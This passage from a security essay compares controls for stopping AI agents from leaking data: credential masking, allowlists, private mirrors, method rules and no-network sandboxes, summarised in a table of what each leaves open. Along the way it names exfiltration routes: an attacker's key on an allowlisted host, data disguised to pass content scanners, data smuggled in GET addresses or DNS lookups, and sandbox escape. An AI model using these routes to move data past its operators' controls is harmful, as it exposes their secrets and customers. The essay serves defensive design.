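*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) tested a similar design in September. For the test to pass, a request to the service that owned the credential had to succeed, so an offline sandbox would fail. The credential also had to be withheld from an unrelated service and from servers that repeat whatever they receive. All five probes of the host restriction passed. This is encouraging, but five probes on one platform can't show how well the design would withstand a determined attacker.

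Masking alone wouldn't have stopped the Cowork leak. The attacker's key wasn't a placeholder, so a masking proxy would have had nothing to swap. Because the host was on the allowlist, the proxy would have forwarded the request with the attacker's key in place.

simedw's proxy also gives the agent placeholders, but it rewrites the login headers on every request. If it overwrites whatever key the client sent, an upload with an attacker's key would go to the operator's account. The proxy would then be checking the account in effect, provided that it controls every place where the service accepts a key. simedw presents the feature as a way to hide secrets and doesn't discuss this case, but it may be the more valuable use.

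An agent can still misuse the access a masked secret gives it. *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) addresses this by tying each secret to particular methods and paths as well as a domain, and by scanning outgoing requests for sensitive content. In Zhao's tests, all 80 attacks, across eight categories, succeeded without the system and none succeeded with it. Turning off any one component let the attacks it guarded against succeed again.

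Zhao both built and tested the system, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would work against attackers who adapt to it. Content scanning is probably the easiest part to defeat, because an agent can disguise data before sending it. The prompt in Anthropic's red-team exercise included instructions for Claude to do this.

### Giving the agent less network access

The controls above are meant to separate good requests from bad ones at a destination the agent can reach. If the agent doesn't need the destination, the operator can remove it from the allowlist instead.

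A private mirror, the company's own copy of the packages, lets the operator take the public registry off the allowlist. The mirror should refuse uploads from the agent. If the mirror downloads missing packages on demand, the agent's requests still cause traffic to the public registry. A fixed set of approved packages is therefore safer, though somebody has to keep it up to date.

A mirror is another program that can have flaws, as OpenAI's package proxy did. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that outside evaluators should instruct capable models to try to escape, and should check whether an agent that takes over a supporting service can reach the internet. That would be a better test than reading the allowlist.

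Read-only rules suit destinations that the agent uses only to look things up. Each web request has a method, such as GET, which normally fetches something, or POST, which submits something. Blaxel's filter can allow GET and refuse POST, although any filter has to decrypt HTTPS traffic to read the method. Refusing POST blocks ordinary uploads, but the agent can still send data to the site in the web address of a GET request. The rule also can't be used for an AI model's API, which has to accept submitted prompts.

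Operators can allow destinations only during setup and remove them when the agent no longer needs them. Vercel's scheme, for example, closes the network before untrusted code runs. Packages can run their own code during installation, so the operator should ideally add confidential files after closing the network. The nearest equivalent in Claude Code is auto mode's ability to approve hosts for a single command. This shortens the exposure but does not change who can receive data while the command runs. Administrators who want a fixed allowlist can turn off these temporary additions.

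The strictest option is a sandbox with no network. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends this as the usual arrangement for agents on Kubernetes, a system for running containers. Its design separates the agent from the code it runs. The agent can reach internal DNS, a gateway and typically one outside host, which serves the AI model. The code sandbox typically can't reach anything outside. If a task needs the internet, the traffic goes through a proxy that inspects it, and triggers an approval request.

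This separation means that code in the sandbox can't use the AI service to send data out.

Cutting off an agent's network access has to include blocking DNS lookups. simedw found that a container on one of Docker's isolated networks could still make them, and blocked them separately. The agent's results also have to leave the sandbox. If the agent copies a customer's details into code that the company then publishes, network controls won't detect it. Zhao's system requires approval before the agent's changes leave its private copy of the project, which helps if the reviewer reads them.

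The table assumes that each control works as documented.

| Control | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| TLS interception with matching hostnames | Domain fronting through an approved host | Uploads to a stranger's account on that host |
| Path and method rules | Access to other customers' storage where the path names the customer; ordinary uploads where the agent only reads | Accounts that only a key identifies; data inside permitted requests |
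| AWS endpoint policy that names the company's organisation | Outside credentials and outside storage on supported AWS services | Unsupported services, routes around the endpoint and everything outside AWS |
| Google VPC Service Controls | Transfers to resources outside the perimeter on supported Google services | Other companies' services, some metadata and some file storage |
| Microsoft tenant restrictions, sign-in check only | Signing in to an organisation that the policy doesn't allow | Tokens obtained elsewhere and anonymous access |
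| Microsoft tenant restrictions with data protection | Outside tokens on the supported Microsoft services | Outside tokens in third-party applications |
| Credential masking | Theft of the secrets the operator has listed | Keys that an attacker supplies; misuse of the operator's own access |
| Session token check, as in Cowork | Requests to Anthropic's API with any other key | Accounts on every other approved service |
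| Private package mirror | Uploads to strangers' accounts at the public registry | Flaws in the mirror |
| Network access only during setup | Leaks through destinations that the operator has closed | Leaks during setup and through whatever stays open |
| No network, including DNS | Leaks over the network | Escapes from the sandbox; data hidden in the agent's results |
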